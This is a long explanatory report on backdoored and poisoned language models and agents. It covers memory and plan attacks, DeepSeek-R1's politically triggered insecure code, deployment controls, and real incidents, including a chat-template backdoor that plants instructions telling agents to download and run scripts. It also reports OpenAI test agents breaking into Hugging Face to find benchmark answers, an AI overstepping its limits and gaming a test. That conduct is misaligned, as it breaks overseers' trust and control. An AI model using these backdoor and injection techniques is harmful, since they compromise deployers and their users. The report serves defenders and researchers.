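| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 1.0% | 80.1–86.5% | 4.8–27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.5% | 41.7% | 76.5–92.3% | 7.1–85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.8% | 51.4% | 58.7–90.7% | 4.3–79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 72.0% | 58.3% | 64.5–84.5% | 12.5–89.4% |

The attack on Claude's plan almost always failed, but every attack on its memory succeeded. Models that solved more tasks were not safer.

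Attacks often left the agents' ordinary work intact. Under the most successful memory attack, Claude carried out the attacker's operation in 86.5% of cases and still solved 85.4% of its tasks, more than without an attack. The researchers judged the solutions with unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right results), so a company relying on such tests would have seen nothing wrong.

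These attacks compromise the downstream application and can happen to a clean model. They are not backdoors in the sense used here, because the framework alters the plan, the retrieved text or the tool's output and not the model's weights. The first section's description of the three percentages for GPT-based agents also needs a correction. The paper's summary calls them rates of trigger persistence, but its results label the same numbers as average attack success rates, so they measure how often the attacker's behaviour appeared.

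The researchers also tested whether unusually high confidence in the model's output, the signal that CleanGen and ConfGuard rely on, could reveal these attacks. Confidence was only slightly higher for the attacker's text than for other text. This is to be expected if nobody has trained the model to memorise a payload, so the result is weak evidence about agents with a backdoor in their weights.

### Political words and insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

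In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which describes what looked like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model from a Chinese company. The researchers ran the model themselves for their tests, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could have affected the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. Some versions said who the code was for, such as a bank or a think tank, and some added a political detail, such as a location in Taiwan or a connection with the banned religious movement Falun Gong. None of this was relevant to the tasks. The model answered each prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers. A second language model rated the security of the code. In 85 cases that a human also judged, the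 two agreed 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

Without the added words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. The rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%. It also found significantly less secure code after mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, but did not publish those rates.

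Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad case, and a rough calculation supports some caution. Each version of the instructions received 250 answers, so even if the true rate were 19% for all 121 versions, the highest observed rate would probably be about 25% by chance. The Tibet figure is only slightly above that. Several related political subjects had the same effect, which is stronger evidence, but it is hard to judge how strong without their rates.

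Even if the effect is real, it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, and the results don't look like something an attacker chose. Planted backdoors usually make a rare behaviour common, but in the worst published case here, about 73% of answers still had no severe flaw. The flaws also varied, and one answer contained invalid code, which would be of little use to an attacker who wanted victims to install it.

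CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Researchers have seen such spillover before, when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly elsewhere, and call it emergent misalignment. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer, which looks more like political censorship than sabotage.

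This explanation is plausible but untested. Settling it would require DeepSeek's training data or a copy of the model trained without the political material. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even stronger effects, so the behaviour can evidently pass from one model to another, whatever its cause.

A planted flaw is easy to mistake for an accidental one, because models also write insecure code without a trigger. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company OX Security asked three AI app builders, Lovable, Base44 and Bolt, for a simple wiki. All three produced a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in other visitors' browsers, even when the request included the word "secure".

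### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies may differ in how they count code that a person and a model wrote together. The figures are therefore better evidence that both companies rely heavily on AI to write code than that one relies on it more than the other.

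*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how such growth affects code review. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. Engineers had nearly reached that target after ten months, by which time about 90% of changes were labelled as AI-written.

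Review did not keep pace with the number of code changes. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many, automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers later undid or repaired changes at about the same rate as before. That is reassuring about ordinary bugs, which people notice because something stops working, but a planted security flaw breaks nothing, so it would not affect the rate until someone found it. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use, so reviewers elsewhere may have been under less strain.

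A larger study relies on developers' own accounts. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers described fatigue and reviews that were shallow or skipped. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

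Of the 322 developers who answered the question, 71% said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This is a sensible use of limited time if automated tools catch small mistakes, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to hide a flaw in one line of a page of code that does what the programmer asked for.

Organisations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require human review of every change.

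Automated review may fail if the model that checks the code has the same backdoor as the model that wrote it, because the trigger in the file may affect both. The studies above did not test this, but models that analyse code can also have backdoors. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers on attacks and defences for models that interpret or write code, and gives variable names and code that never runs as examples of triggers. A company can reduce the risk of a shared backdoor by using a reviewer from an unrelated model family.

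### What the usual checks catch

Tests mostly check that a program's intended features work, and those features usually still work when the code has a subtle security flaw. In the order-lookup example, a test would catch the missing check only if it tried to open another customer's order. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may leave that test out.

**Static analysis** scans code for dangerous patterns without running it, and works well on familiar flaws. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, an existing rule for the scanner Semgrep found every file that openly contained one of the planted flaws. The same rule could catch that flaw in the model's later suggestions to programmers. The researchers left this defence out of their evaluation because an attacker can choose a payload with no security flaw, such as recommending one cloud company's libraries over a rival's.

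Scanners have more trouble detecting missing safeguards. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community, the model built a sign-up form and an administrators' panel but no working login control, so anyone could open the panel. A general-purpose scanner can't easily identify which pages should be private.

Code review by someone who knows the product is probably the best chance of catching that kind of flaw, provided the reviewer has time to ask who should be able to open each page. Companies could reserve slow, careful review for code that handles logins, payments, encryption or personal data.

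**Pinning dependencies** means fixing the exact version of each piece of outside code that a product uses, ideally with a fingerprint of the file. An attacker who later takes over a package then can't slip a malicious update into the product. Pinning doesn't help if a backdoored model recommended a malicious package in the first place, and it doesn't protect against flaws in the company's own code or a script that an agent fetches and runs directly.

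None of the studies above measured how often these checks catch flaws that an attacker has deliberately made subtle. Combining the checks helps less than it might seem, because an attacker can try out common tests and public scanners in advance and choose a flaw that passes both. If tests, static analysis and review each caught half of all flaws independently, one in eight would get through. If the flaws were chosen to pass the first two checks, only review could catch them, and half would get through.

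### Whether an attacker can plant flaws that fit each codebase

The command that survived clean post-training in Hu and colleagues' agents was fixed text, so a company that knew what to look for could search for it. A backdoor that tailored a different flaw to each codebase would be much harder to find. It is still an open question whether an attacker can plant one that survives clean post-training as reliably.

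A tailored flaw may be harder to teach a model because it would lack the repetition that helps a model learn a fixed payload. Even the specific flaws in Aghakhani and colleagues' study faded with longer training. For one flaw, the attack using openly poisoned files had a ten-suggestion success rate of 72.5% after two passes over the data but 45% after ten, although the poison was present in every pass. Training on clean data might make such a flaw fade faster.

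On the other hand, models can already write insecure code in many ways, so a backdoor may only have to make the model use one of them. The insecure-code model in *Sleeper Agents* was trained to write insecure code in general, not one fixed line, and its backdoor persisted through safety training. But the researchers trained it directly, which gave them far more control than an attacker who can only publish text would have.

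Limiting the flaws to one victim is also difficult. Aghakhani and colleagues tried a trigger that identified a particular developer's files. After three passes, between 45% and 75% of prompts produced the flaw within 50 suggestions, depending on the method. All the prompts contained the trigger, so the test does not show how well the attack spared other developers. When Schuster and colleagues poisoned only the data, their targeted attacks also affected other projects.

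In a convincing experiment, researchers would plant the rule during pretraining, give the model realistic clean post-training, and then ask it to change codebases it had never seen. They would have to confirm that an attacker could exploit the resulting flaws, and run the same tasks without the trigger for comparison, since even clean models write many flaws by accident. To detect a rise from 19% to 27% reliably, they would need roughly 430 programs with the trigger and 430 without it, which is feasible for researchers who planted the trigger themselves.

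## Limiting the damage inside an application

A company that deploys someone else's model may never find out whether it has a backdoor, but the company still decides what the model can read, which commands it can run and who sees its outputs before they take effect. The US standards agency NIST recommends in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that developers treat models as "untrusted system components" and design applications to limit the harm from outputs that an attacker controls.

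These limits have to be enforced outside the model. An operating system can block a downloaded script from running regardless of what is in the model's weights. If the deployer only instructs the model never to run such scripts, a backdoor in the weights could make it run one anyway.

The measures below reduce the expected harm from a backdoor by lowering factors other than the attack success rate, so the backdoor still activates as often as before.

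| Measure | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Harm per effect | Someone has to grant more access when a task needs it |
| Sandbox | Harm per effect | The agent can't work directly on live systems |
| Restricted network access | Outputs that take effect, and sometimes trigger encounters | The agent can't freely look things up or install software |
| List of permitted actions | Outputs that take effect | Unusual but legitimate tasks fail |
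| Human confirmation | Outputs that take effect unchecked | Delay and attention |
| Logging | Later effects, once someone notices the attack | Storage, and a new collection of private data |
| Return to an earlier model | Deployments that run the backdoor | The newer model's improvements |

There is little measured evidence that any of these measures work against backdoors, so the case for them rests mostly on how known payloads work. Hu and colleagues consider controls on an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data. They recommend sandboxes, minimal permissions, lists of permitted actions and human confirmation, but did not test them on their own agents. NIST describes research on agent security as being at an early stage and warns that new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee.

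### Permissions, sandboxes and network rules

Deployers can limit the damage from a backdoor by giving an agent only the access its task needs, which security specialists call least privilege. In *BackdoorAgent*'s programming tests, the payload was a destructive operation such as deleting a database. An agent that could only read the database could not have deleted it, even when the trigger worked. But an agent that updates customer records needs permission to change them, which a backdoor can misuse. The deployer can narrow that permission, for example by allowing changes to one record at a time and no deletions.

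Permissions also matter for assistants that search private files. If the assistant can fetch only documents that the person asking is already allowed to open, a payload that copies out retrieved text gives that person nothing new. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in three other countries, recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input data, so a summary of confidential records stays confidential.

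A sandbox is a closed environment with its own files and few connections to the rest of the machine. A coding agent can work there on a copy of a project, so a malicious script can damage only the copy. But the script can read any passwords or customer data that someone has put in the sandbox to make the agent more useful. The finished code also leaves the sandbox, along with any flaw the model has written into it.

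Network rules would have been especially effective against the agents in Hu and colleagues' study, which wrote commands to download and run an attacker's script. If an agent could connect only to approved addresses, and the attacker's was not among them, the download would have failed. The researchers were not trying to complete real attacks, so their attack success rates count the commands that the agents wrote. To check that the commands would have worked, they had a language model judge them. It classified 98.5% of those triggered by a file path, and 93.7% of those triggered by a rare string, as commands that would download and run the script. The same network rule would have stopped the shopping agent in Fogel and colleagues' demonstration from sending card details to an unknown server.

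An attacker can get around this by hosting the script on a site that developers need, such as a public code repository. A company can instead keep its own copies of approved software packages and block the public sites, but someone has to maintain the copies, and developers have to wait for new ones.

Blocking outside pages also reduces the number of triggers an attacker can deliver. It has no effect on triggers already inside the company, such as file paths containing the company's name. Removing these paths from the agent's input would make the agent much less useful, so Hu and colleagues prefer to monitor the agent's actions.

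### Permitted actions and human confirmation

A list of permitted actions works best when each action is narrowly defined. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to issue refunds only to the original card and only up to a fixed amount. A simple program can enforce these limits without understanding the conversation.

Lists of permitted actions are harder to write for agents that use a command line, because one permitted program can do many things. A coding agent usually needs to run a project's tests, and if it can also edit those tests, it can run almost any code. A stricter list would prevent this but also stop much of the work developers want from the agent.

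An application can ask a person to confirm actions that are sometimes legitimate and sometimes dangerous, but this is practical only if it asks rarely. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 67 minutes. If ten of them delete data, send messages or contact a new address, checking only those would take just over three minutes.

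People who get too many requests will probably start approving them without reading them. The studies above did not measure this for agents' commands, but the code reviewers in He and colleagues' study behaved similarly. The confirmation screen should also show the exact command, because the model may have written the accompanying description. In Fogel and colleagues' trials, the backdoored coding agent inserted a link but did not mention it in its summary.

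### Logging and going back to an earlier model

Logs help a company find out what happened, who else it affected and what the affected cases had in common, but they don't prevent the first harmful effect. To be useful for this, a log has to record the full input (including any retrieved documents), the output, the action and the exact version of the model, adapter and chat template.

NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack detected while a model is in use back to the training examples responsible. A deployer can rarely do this alone, because the model's maker has the training data. The deployer's records are therefore most useful if the maker is willing to investigate them.

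Monitoring averages is much less informative. NSA advises organisations to monitor inputs and outputs, and suggests that a gradual change probably means the incoming data have drifted, while an abrupt change is more likely to mean an attack. But a backdoor with a rare trigger, like the one in the earlier discharge summary example, may not cause either kind of change in the averages.

If the company finds a backdoor, it can switch to an earlier model. This works well when a recent change, such as a new adapter, introduced the backdoor. It fails if the earlier version has the same backdoor, which is quite possible when the poisoned data was in a pretraining set that several versions share. Switching also won't restore deleted files or make stolen passwords safe again, so the company needs backups and a way to replace its credentials. Customers of a closed model depend on the vendor to keep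 the old version available.

Bad data is easier to remove if the model never trained on it. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, published by the community security project OWASP, suggests keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database instead of training the model on it. The company can then correct or delete a harmful record without retraining. The guidance also recommends version control for training data, so that developers can see what changed and when.

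### Why plausible wrong answers get through

Most of these measures limit what a model can do to other systems, for example by blocking connections to unapproved network addresses. They are much weaker when the payload is a plausible wrong answer, because the application has to let the model give answers. In healthcare, for example, no permission setting can block a recommendation of the wrong drug for a patient while allowing the right one.

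Human confirmation is weaker for the same reason. A developer can often spot a suspicious command without redoing the agent's work, for example when it downloads a script during a task that needs no download. To catch a wrong drug recommendation, a clinician has to know which drug the patient should have. People usually ask a search assistant because they don't know the answer, and no one else checks the answer before they see it.

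The measures therefore protect users of coding agents more than patients or people searching the web. Even with coding agents, they mainly protect the developer's machine. The agent is allowed to write code, so none of these controls stop it from adding an insecure line, which reaches the product unless code review or a scanner catches it.

A hospital can still limit some of the harm by letting a model draft prescriptions but not issue them, and by using conventional software to reject doses outside a fixed range. These controls stop gross errors, but a permitted drug at a normal dose passes even if it is wrong for the patient. Browsing assistants that buy things or send messages benefit from the same controls as other agents. For an assistant that only answers questions, the main option is to check the answer. OWASP recommends comparing outputs with trusted sources, but the medical knowledge-graph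 check shows that this can produce many false alarms.

### Comparing models from two suppliers

Another way to check an answer is to ask a second model from an unrelated supplier and see whether the answers differ. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them.

The value of this depends on whether the second model has the same backdoor. Suppose the first model gives the attacker's wrong answer to 80% of questions that contain the trigger. A clean second model gives that same wrong answer by chance 2% of the time. The comparison misses the attack when both models give it:

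- Clean second model: 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6% of triggered questions
- Second model with the same backdoor and the same success rate: 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%

The deployer usually won't know which case applies. If s is the chance that the second model learned the backdoor from the same poisoned data, the average share of triggered questions on which both models give the wrong answer is:

missed = 0.80 × [(1 − s) × 0.02 + s × 0.80]

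| Chance that the second model has the same backdoor | Triggered questions where both are wrong | Planted answers that the comparison catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 98% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 90% |
| 50% | 32.8% | 59% |
| 100% | 64.0% | 20% |

Even a 10% chance of shared poison makes the average miss rate about five times as high. The two middle rows also understate the risk, because they average two very different outcomes. In any one attack, the second model either has the backdoor or doesn't, so the comparison catches either only 20% of the planted answers or 98%. The 64% figure also assumes that the two models fail independently of each other. If exactly the same questions activated both backdoors, both models would be wrong 80% of the time and the comparison would catch nothing.

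Comparing two suppliers' models is a good defence against a tampered download, a poisoned adapter or an insider's edit, which are unlikely to affect both suppliers at once. It is weaker against poison on the public web, because many developers train on overlapping crawls. Choosing models of very different sizes may not help much, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant across model sizes. Differences in filtering and post-training might still remove the backdoor from one of the models.

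A deployer cannot easily estimate s. NIST points out that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details of their training data. Two products with different brand names may be built on the same open-weight model, and some models are trained on another model's answers. NIST also warns that models used to detect harmful inputs or outputs may fail together with the model they monitor.

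Comparing answers from different models at least doubles the number of models to run, and models without backdoors often give different answers. If the answers differed on 5% of 10,000 ordinary questions a day, the deployer would have 500 disagreements to resolve, most of them not caused by a backdoor. For free-text answers, the deployer also needs a way to decide whether different wordings mean the same thing. The method is probably most practical for short outputs such as a category, a dose or a yes-or-no decision, and for a small number of high-risk actions.

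### What official guidance recommends

To reduce poisoning, NIST's taxonomy recommends verifying downloaded data, filtering training sets and keeping records of origin. For prompt injection, which current defences don't fully prevent, it suggests giving different models different permissions and letting them reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. Those measures would also limit what a model with a backdoor could do. The taxonomy also cites research in which a model that looked harmless at full precision became harmful when compressed, and it advises organisations to monitor compressed models continuously. NIST deliberately leaves open how an organisation should weigh these risks when deciding whether to use a model.

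The NSA sheet concentrates on data. It advises organisations to be cautious about any model whose developer can't give assurances about its training data, and to consider requiring formal certification that the model is free from known compromised data. Such certification would not cover poisoned data that nobody has found. The sheet also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it.

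Its suggestion that adding clean data can help a model "forget" a small number of poisoned examples is reasonable for false claims. However, Souly and colleagues' experiments, published five months later, suggest that clean data gives little protection against backdoors with a rare trigger. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes a later joint sheet that lists hidden backdoors among the risks of obtaining a model from outside.

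OWASP publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. In its 2025 entry on poisoning, OWASP warns that backdoors are hard to test for and recommends strict sandboxing, mainly to keep unverified data away from the model rather than to contain the model's actions. A separate entry covers supply-chain threats to the integrity of data, models and deployment.

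OWASP replaced that list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition ranks excessive agency (giving an application more power to act than it should have) third, followed by supply-chain risks and poisoning. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking still rests mainly on a community vote, although OWASP also analysed 7,714 incidents for the first time. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, argues that security teams should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should enforce limits on what it can access, decide and do.

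### What is binding, and on whom

None of this guidance is law. NIST calls its taxonomy voluntary, the NSA sheet offers best practices, and OWASP has no regulatory power. A deployer can make parts of the guidance binding by writing them into a contract with the model's supplier.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main cybersecurity provision for AI systems, Article 15, covers only those the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or behaviour. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. Most coding agents and search assistants are unlikely to count as high-risk.

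The high-risk duties have not taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover.

When the model maker and the deployer are different organisations, the Act divides the duties among up to three parties:

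- **The system's provider** is the organisation that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. It carries the Article 15 duty, even if it built the system on someone else's model.
- **The deployer**, such as a hospital that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
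- **The maker of a general-purpose model** has had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on the model. Makers of the models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that adapted a general assistant for emergency triage would therefore take on the Article 15 duty.

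The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of their components, covering the information and technical access the providers need. This helps least with models that anyone can download, because makers of free, open-source models don't have to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. A small company that built a triage tool on such a model could be fully responsible for meeting Article 15 while knowing little about the training data beyond the public summary that the Act requires.

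## What attackers have done, and how the routes compare

Attackers have put malicious files on model hubs many times, but nearly all of the known files contained ordinary malicious code and did not change the model's weights.

### Malicious uploads and fake models

In 2024 the software security company JFrog found about 100 uploads on Hugging Face that could harm the computer of anyone who loaded them, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. Most looked like harmless proofs of concept, but JFrog judged ten to be truly malicious. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that another company, ReversingLabs, also found models that gave an outsider remote control of the machine.

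Attacks can be hard to tell from experiments. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an upload that posed as a language model but contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte file that opened a connection to an outside server. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The account's name included the words "Testing Space", so the upload may have been a test.

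In May 2026, a fake model appeared on Hugging Face imitating Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal details from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the original's description and added a start-up script that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Within 18 hours the fake was top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated that number, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Attackers can fake download counts, so developers who choose models by popularity can be misled.

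The Next Web (2026) wrote in May that Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for agent add-ons, had been "systematically compromised" with hundreds of malicious entries. That wording is too strong for Hugging Face. It hosts more than three million public model repositories, so a model picked at random is very unlikely to be malicious, although people don't choose models at random.

### A template backdoor in a real attack

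In November 2026 a researcher reported what seems to be the first real attack to use a backdoor with a trigger and a payload. The attackers put the backdoor in the chat template, not the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models from two accounts.

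Three of the models came from an account called timdedid. Their template checks whether the user's latest message contains a short phrase found in many ordinary questions. If so, it adds a fake operator instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download a script and run it out of sight. Fogel and colleagues had tested much the same attack in the laboratory. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the three models were identical copies with only 1.7 billion weights. Nobody has reported how often such a small model follows the instruction.

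In the other two models, from an account called Mir2k, the attacker added a trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the computer) to the end of each file, in a part that the software running the model does not read. An instruction in the template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. This was not a backdoor in the sense used here, because the instruction applied to every conversation and any user could see the strange command.

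The attackers' models were downloaded 2,428 times, which Düzgün's title presents as more than 2,400 victims. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The number could be quite small, because Mir2k's two models, which account for 1,946 of the downloads, had clean templates when the attacker uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. The attacker added the malicious instruction only on the 26th, so anyone who downloaded the models before then has the trojan but not the command that starts it.

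Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen found an exact copy of one still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates, though some may be researchers' test files rather than attacks.

Pillar Security demonstrated poisoned templates in July 2025, about 16 months before the technique appeared in a known attack. One case can't establish a usual delay, but it is a reason to take laboratory demonstrations seriously even if no attacker has used them yet.

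### The break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder inside a model hub could alter a trusted model at its usual address, which would be worse than uploading a fake. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face's internal systems to look for the benchmark's answers (Fortune, 2026).

The agents probably did not change any hosted model. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. Its investigation was still unfinished, but a later and much more detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), supports a similar conclusion. According to that timeline, the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark, and affected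 no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. Changing a model also would not have helped the agents find the answers.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents gained write access to some systems and read a file containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that reached users, but this does not show that such a change was impossible, and an intruder with a different aim might have tried to make one.

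### No confirmed backdoor in a deployed model's weights

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a deployed language model. PoisonGPT, Paxton-Fear's coding model and Microsoft's Lazarus were demonstrations. Even if the effect seen in DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is real, it could well be an accident of training.

Attempts to seed public training data are also hard to prove. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network might be publishing for AI crawlers. If so, this was data poisoning but not a known backdoor, because the claims it spread had no trigger.

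Insiders have interfered with AI systems, but no one has shown that they planted a backdoor. ByteDance said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. In May 2025 xAI said that an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok had made it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok raised the topic in unrelated conversations, and users noticed almost at once.

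The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no backdoor exists, because hardly anyone can find one. Düzgün's scan could check templates and detect extra data at the end of a file, but did not test how the models behaved. A victim who sees the payload may take it for an ordinary mistake. Even an investigator who finds the trigger still has to show that someone planted it.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such a backdoor exists in a deployed model or that none does. The value of hearing nothing depends on the chance that, if one existed, somebody would have confirmed it by now:

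- With a 10% chance of discovery, the estimate falls from 50% to 47%.
- With a 90% chance of discovery, it falls from 50% to 9%.

The first figure is probably more accurate for a backdoor in the weights that has rarely or never activated. The lack of reports is better evidence about backdoors that attackers use often, since repeated thefts give investigators something to trace.

### Cheaper ways to attack

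A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers have easier options. An attacker with a working password can often get what they want without tampering with a model. The security company KELA counted at least 347 million login details that malware had stolen from about 3.9 million computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Tricking people also takes little effort. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign at the end of November 2026 in which attackers created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours. They linked these to 3,501 Hugging Face pages that advertised cheats for the game Roblox, and persuaded visitors to run a command that installed a password stealer. In January, other attackers had used Hugging Face only to store a malicious Android app, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked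 to send out Android malware*. Malicious software packages, like the ones published under a Red Hat name in June, run as soon as a developer installs them.

These methods also let an attacker correct mistakes. ThreatRoundup reports that Mir2k's owner replaced the malicious templates twice on 26 November. The first version looked for the model file in one folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile. An attacker using prompt injection can similarly write a web page, test it on a search assistant and reword it the same afternoon.

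Someone who poisons public text has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a product release, which may take a year or more. They don't know which of their documents a developer will use, and may never learn why an attack failed. The delay makes poisoning of little use to a criminal who wants money quickly. Mir2k's trojan, by contrast, stole passwords, targeted cryptocurrency wallets and used idle computers to mine digital currency.

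This is a strong argument against public-data poisoning as a tool for ordinary crime, but a much weaker one against tampered downloads, because an attacker can build a tampered model quickly and cheaply and see whether anyone downloads it. Attackers already upload tampered files, so they would only have to move the hidden rule into the model's weights. They have little reason to do so now, since templates are easier to edit and Pillar Security says that people do not yet treat them as security-relevant code. If hubs started to review every template, as they reasonably could, the weights would become a more attractive hiding place.

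### What a backdoor offers in return

The main advantage of a backdoor is that one successful attack can affect many products. A stolen password opens one person's accounts, and a malicious web page affects only the assistants that read it. A backdoor in a popular base model is present in every product built on that model, unless later training removes it.

An attacker can also delay a backdoor's activation. Mir2k's templates stayed clean for two to four days, while a rule in the weights could stay inactive for months, until a product had passed its tests and was handling real customers' data. Waiting is risky for the attacker, because companies often replace their models and an upgrade may remove the backdoor before anyone uses it.

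Finally, a backdoor can get through a security review that would catch easier attacks. Reviewers normally examine an application's code, the packages it uses and who can log in. Even when done well, these checks don't cover the model's weights, where the backdoor is.

Few attackers need a backdoor in a language model. Backdoors are most useful to patient, well-funded attackers, such as an intelligence service that wants access to an organisation with good ordinary security. These attackers try to avoid discovery, so the known incidents, which mostly involve thieves, are a poor guide to what they do.

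### Four routes compared

The table compares four ways to plant a backdoor. Survival and detectability correspond roughly to what Fendley and colleagues call persistence and stealthiness. The entries are judgments based on the experiments and incidents described so far, not measurements on a common scale.

| | Public-data poisoning | Tampered download | Insider at the model maker | Deployer's own fine-tuning data or retrieval components |
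|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Ability to publish text that crawlers collect | An account on a model hub | A job there, or a stolen staff account | Ability to add records or documents, or to supply the retriever |
| **Cost** | Little per document, but a harmful command may need hundreds of thousands | Under $100 in one demonstration; less for a template | Little computing power, but a high personal risk or a difficult break-in | Very low for people who already enter the data, such as hospital staff |
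| **Reach** | Potentially many models from several makers | Everyone who uses the file or a copy of it | All the maker's customers | Usually one organisation, or one supplier's customers |
| **Control over the target** | Poor; the attacker chooses a trigger but not which models learn it | Good over behaviour, poor over who downloads it | Good, if the trigger identifies a particular customer | Very good |
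| **Survival** | Uncertain; clean post-training removes some backdoors and not others | Good if users run the file unchanged | Good until the maker replaces the model | Until the deployer retrains the model or replaces the component |
| **Detectability** | Hard to find in either the corpus or the weights | Easy in a template that someone reads, hard in weights | Hard for customers; easier for a maker that keeps logs and old versions | Easier, because the deployer can inspect its own data |
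| **Strength of evidence** | Good experiments, mostly on small models and simple payloads; no confirmed backdoor in use | Good experiments, and real attacks through code and templates | Technical demonstrations; no confirmed backdoor | Experiments, often on older models; no confirmed backdoor |

Attacks that reach more victims mostly give the attacker less control over who those victims are. Someone who poisons the public web may affect thousands of companies but can't target a particular one, while someone who poisons a hospital's records knows which hospital will be harmed. An insider at a model maker is the exception, with wide reach and good control, but that access is hard to get.

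The last column covers two attacks that need different repairs. A deployer can replace a backdoored retriever without changing the language model, but if the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the deployer has to go back to the original model and fine-tune it again.

### Two worked cases

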